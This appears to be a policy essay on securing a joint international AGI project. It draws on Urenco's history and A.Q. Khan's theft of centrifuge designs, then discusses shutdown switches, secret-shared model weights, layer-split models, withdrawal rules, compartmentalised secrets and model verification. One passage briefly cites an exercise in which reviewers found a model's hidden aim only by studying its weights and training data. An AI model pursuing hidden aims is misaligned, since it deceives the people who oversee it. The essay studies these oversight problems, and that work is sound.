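Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each developed gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the isotope used in reactors and bombs. In the *Treaty of Almelo* (1970), which came into force in July 1971, they agreed to develop and use the process together. According to WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the partners set up one company to enrich uranium and another to develop and make centrifuges. The enrichment business became Urenco.

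Urenco's partners at first kept three centrifuge designs. Britain ran its own at Capenhurst in England, while the Dutch and Germans ran theirs in separate pilot plants at Almelo in the Netherlands. If West Germany had left in the early years, it would have kept its design and engineers but lost access to its plant. West Germany gained a plant on its own territory, at Gronau, in the 1980s. By 2013 each partner country had an enrichment plant, and Urenco had nearly 30 per cent of the world market, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

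Centrifuge development became more integrated as the plants spread out. A 2005 treaty with France, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, describes Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), a joint venture between Urenco and the French company Areva that would develop and manufacture centrifuges. Urenco now buys its centrifuges from ETC, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Managing Urenco's centrifuges*. A partner that left today would keep a working plant, but could not expand it alone without taking over part of ETC or building a replacement for ETC.

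Urenco is a useful precedent for combining shared research with facilities in several countries, but its founders were military allies selling a commercial product, so none had much reason to leave. Urenco's best-known security failure came from an employee of a subcontractor.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in 1972. *Part 1* (2021), the first in a series of articles about him, summarises a British government file on his case. Khan's clearance covered only "restricted" documents, but after a misunderstanding he received secret ones. The project's three governments were supposed to approve any worker from another country. A Dutch security officer failed to tell their joint commission about Khan, and later had to retire.

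Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge. He took documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and asked colleagues to photograph drawings. Someone saw him in a production area with a writing pad. The Dutch removed him from centrifuge work in 1975 because of security concerns, and he returned to Pakistan that year. He then kept asking people at Urenco and its contractors for more information. He denied at the time that he had passed on the documents, and it became clear only in 1979 how serious the affair was.

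The designs saved Pakistan years of research, but it still had to build and run thousands of delicate machines. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes how Pakistan sent purchasing agents to its embassies to obtain the equipment it lacked. By most accounts, Pakistan took most of a decade to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. A thief with a usable copy of an AI model's weights would need only enough chips to run the model.

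The German design leaked through a Dutch firm, so sharing a secret exposed it to the partner with the weakest security. Officials had also assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge technology, although vetting did not cover the risk that this knowledge might help another country build a bomb. A joint AI project would have a similar problem with loyal, well-vetted staff, who might leak nothing while their country was a member, then take home everything they had learned when it withdrew.

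### Shut-off switches and split weights

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving the leaders of every founding state access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, mainly to stop the US from taking control once the project had built AGI. It acknowledges that the US might well refuse, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the US would own 52 of every 67, so the other eight founders could destroy only 22 per cent of them.

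Giving every member a switch also makes a wrongful shutdown more likely. If each of nine governments had a 1 per cent chance a year of wrongly shutting down the project, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 9 per cent a year. Requiring two governments to act would lower it to about 0.3 per cent, but if only one government detected a takeover, it could not shut the project down.

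The country hosting a data centre might also block the shutdown signal. Scher and colleagues describe chips that keep working only while several governments renew their licences, so blocking outside signals would stop the chips. Another of their options is to put important machines in third countries, where the remaining members could have them confiscated or destroyed if their owner left. The third country could then seize the machines for itself.

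Stopping the chips does not erase copies of the weights, so Forethought would encrypt the weights and divide them so that unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founding members. It suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which can split the encryption key. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member knows a different point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and find the key. One member alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

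With nine founders, the project would use a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. A departing state could not unlock the weights alone, or even with four others. But if four founders left and took their points with them, the remaining five could not unlock the weights either. Whenever a member announced that it was leaving, the project would therefore have to issue new points while at least six members were still willing to cooperate.

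Ordinary encryption protects stored weights better than weights in use, because chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to train and run a model without any participant holding all of it at once. Each participant runs a few neighbouring layers. To stop anyone from collecting the whole model piece by piece, the system keeps changing the weights on both sides of each boundary between participants in ways that cancel out.

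For example, suppose one piece multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 2, for a total of 12. If the pieces are changed to multiply by 3 and 4, the total is still 12, but a thief who combined the old 6 with the new 4 would get 24. Real models use large tables of numbers instead of single multipliers. On two models of about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, 10,000 such changes left performance almost unchanged, and a change every 30 seconds slowed responses by only 3 per cent. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched pieces took at least 60 per cent of the data needed to train one from scratch.

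However, Long and colleagues assume that no participant controls more than a small share of the machines. Suppose a project splits a model into eight pieces and places four copies of each on machines chosen at random. A state with a sixteenth of the machines would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of holding all eight pieces at any given moment. A state with half the machines, like the US in Forethought's plan, would have a 60 per cent chance.

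The project could avoid this by always running some pieces of the model outside the US, so that neither side would have a complete model if the US left. But each token would then require a round trip across an ocean. At 80 milliseconds per round trip, a 1,000-token answer would take 80 seconds longer. Research jobs that ran many requests at once could tolerate the delay better than a service for the public.

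Exit rules could give the other members time to respond. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement to limit AI, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Scher and colleagues would require a year, during which the departing state would have to surrender its advanced chips or permanently disable them. After leaving, the state could still face sabotage or military attack if it tried to build superintelligence. They admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. In a joint project, a departing member could use a long notice period to copy code, so it should lose access to new work on the day it gives notice.

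### Compartments and checking

A state that knew the project's methods could train its own model even without the weights. Brundage thinks "segmentation", his plan for dividing the algorithmic secrets among employees, could be critical if outside developers can get plenty of compute. If segmentation harmed trust too much, he would rely on the project's lead in compute instead.

Compartments protect secrets much better against one leaker than against a government that withdraws. Suppose the project has ten secret methods, each of which makes training 1.5 times as efficient, and the gains multiply. Someone who knew all ten could make training 58 times as efficient, while someone who knew three could make it only 3.4 times as efficient. But if a government called home 20 people who each knew three methods chosen at random, they would have a 99 per cent chance of knowing all ten between them.

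The project could reduce this risk by keeping each country's citizens out of certain compartments, but an integrated team would then start to resemble a set of national teams. It would also need to compartmentalise its AI systems, because an assistant that had read all the code could explain any of it to anyone.

Compartments also make it harder for members to check each other's work. Reviewers in Anthropic's exercise found the hidden aim only when they could study the weights and training data. Brundage's plan contains this conflict, because he wants companies both to test each other's systems and to protect their secrets. He suggests letting outside scientists study the inner workings of the best models through specially designed interfaces and on-site research, without giving them copies.

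This could ease the conflict because testing a model and building one require different information. A reviewer looking for a hidden aim may need to examine the weights and search the training data, but probably doesn't need the code that made training cheap. If reviewers working at a secure site suspected that a training method had caused a fault, a few permanent staff with full access could investigate. Similarly, Urenco's plant in New Mexico runs ETC's centrifuges on "black box" terms that keep their design secret from the Americans.

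Scher and colleagues propose stricter separation, with a neutral technical body testing models at its own sites or at monitored data centres. Member governments could learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results, but would get no access to a model they had not trained unless its owner agreed. A government that distrusted the summary would have little other evidence to check it against. The body could let governments submit their own tests and see the results, but it would have to limit how many of the model's answers they received, because a state with enough answers could train its own model to imitate the project's.
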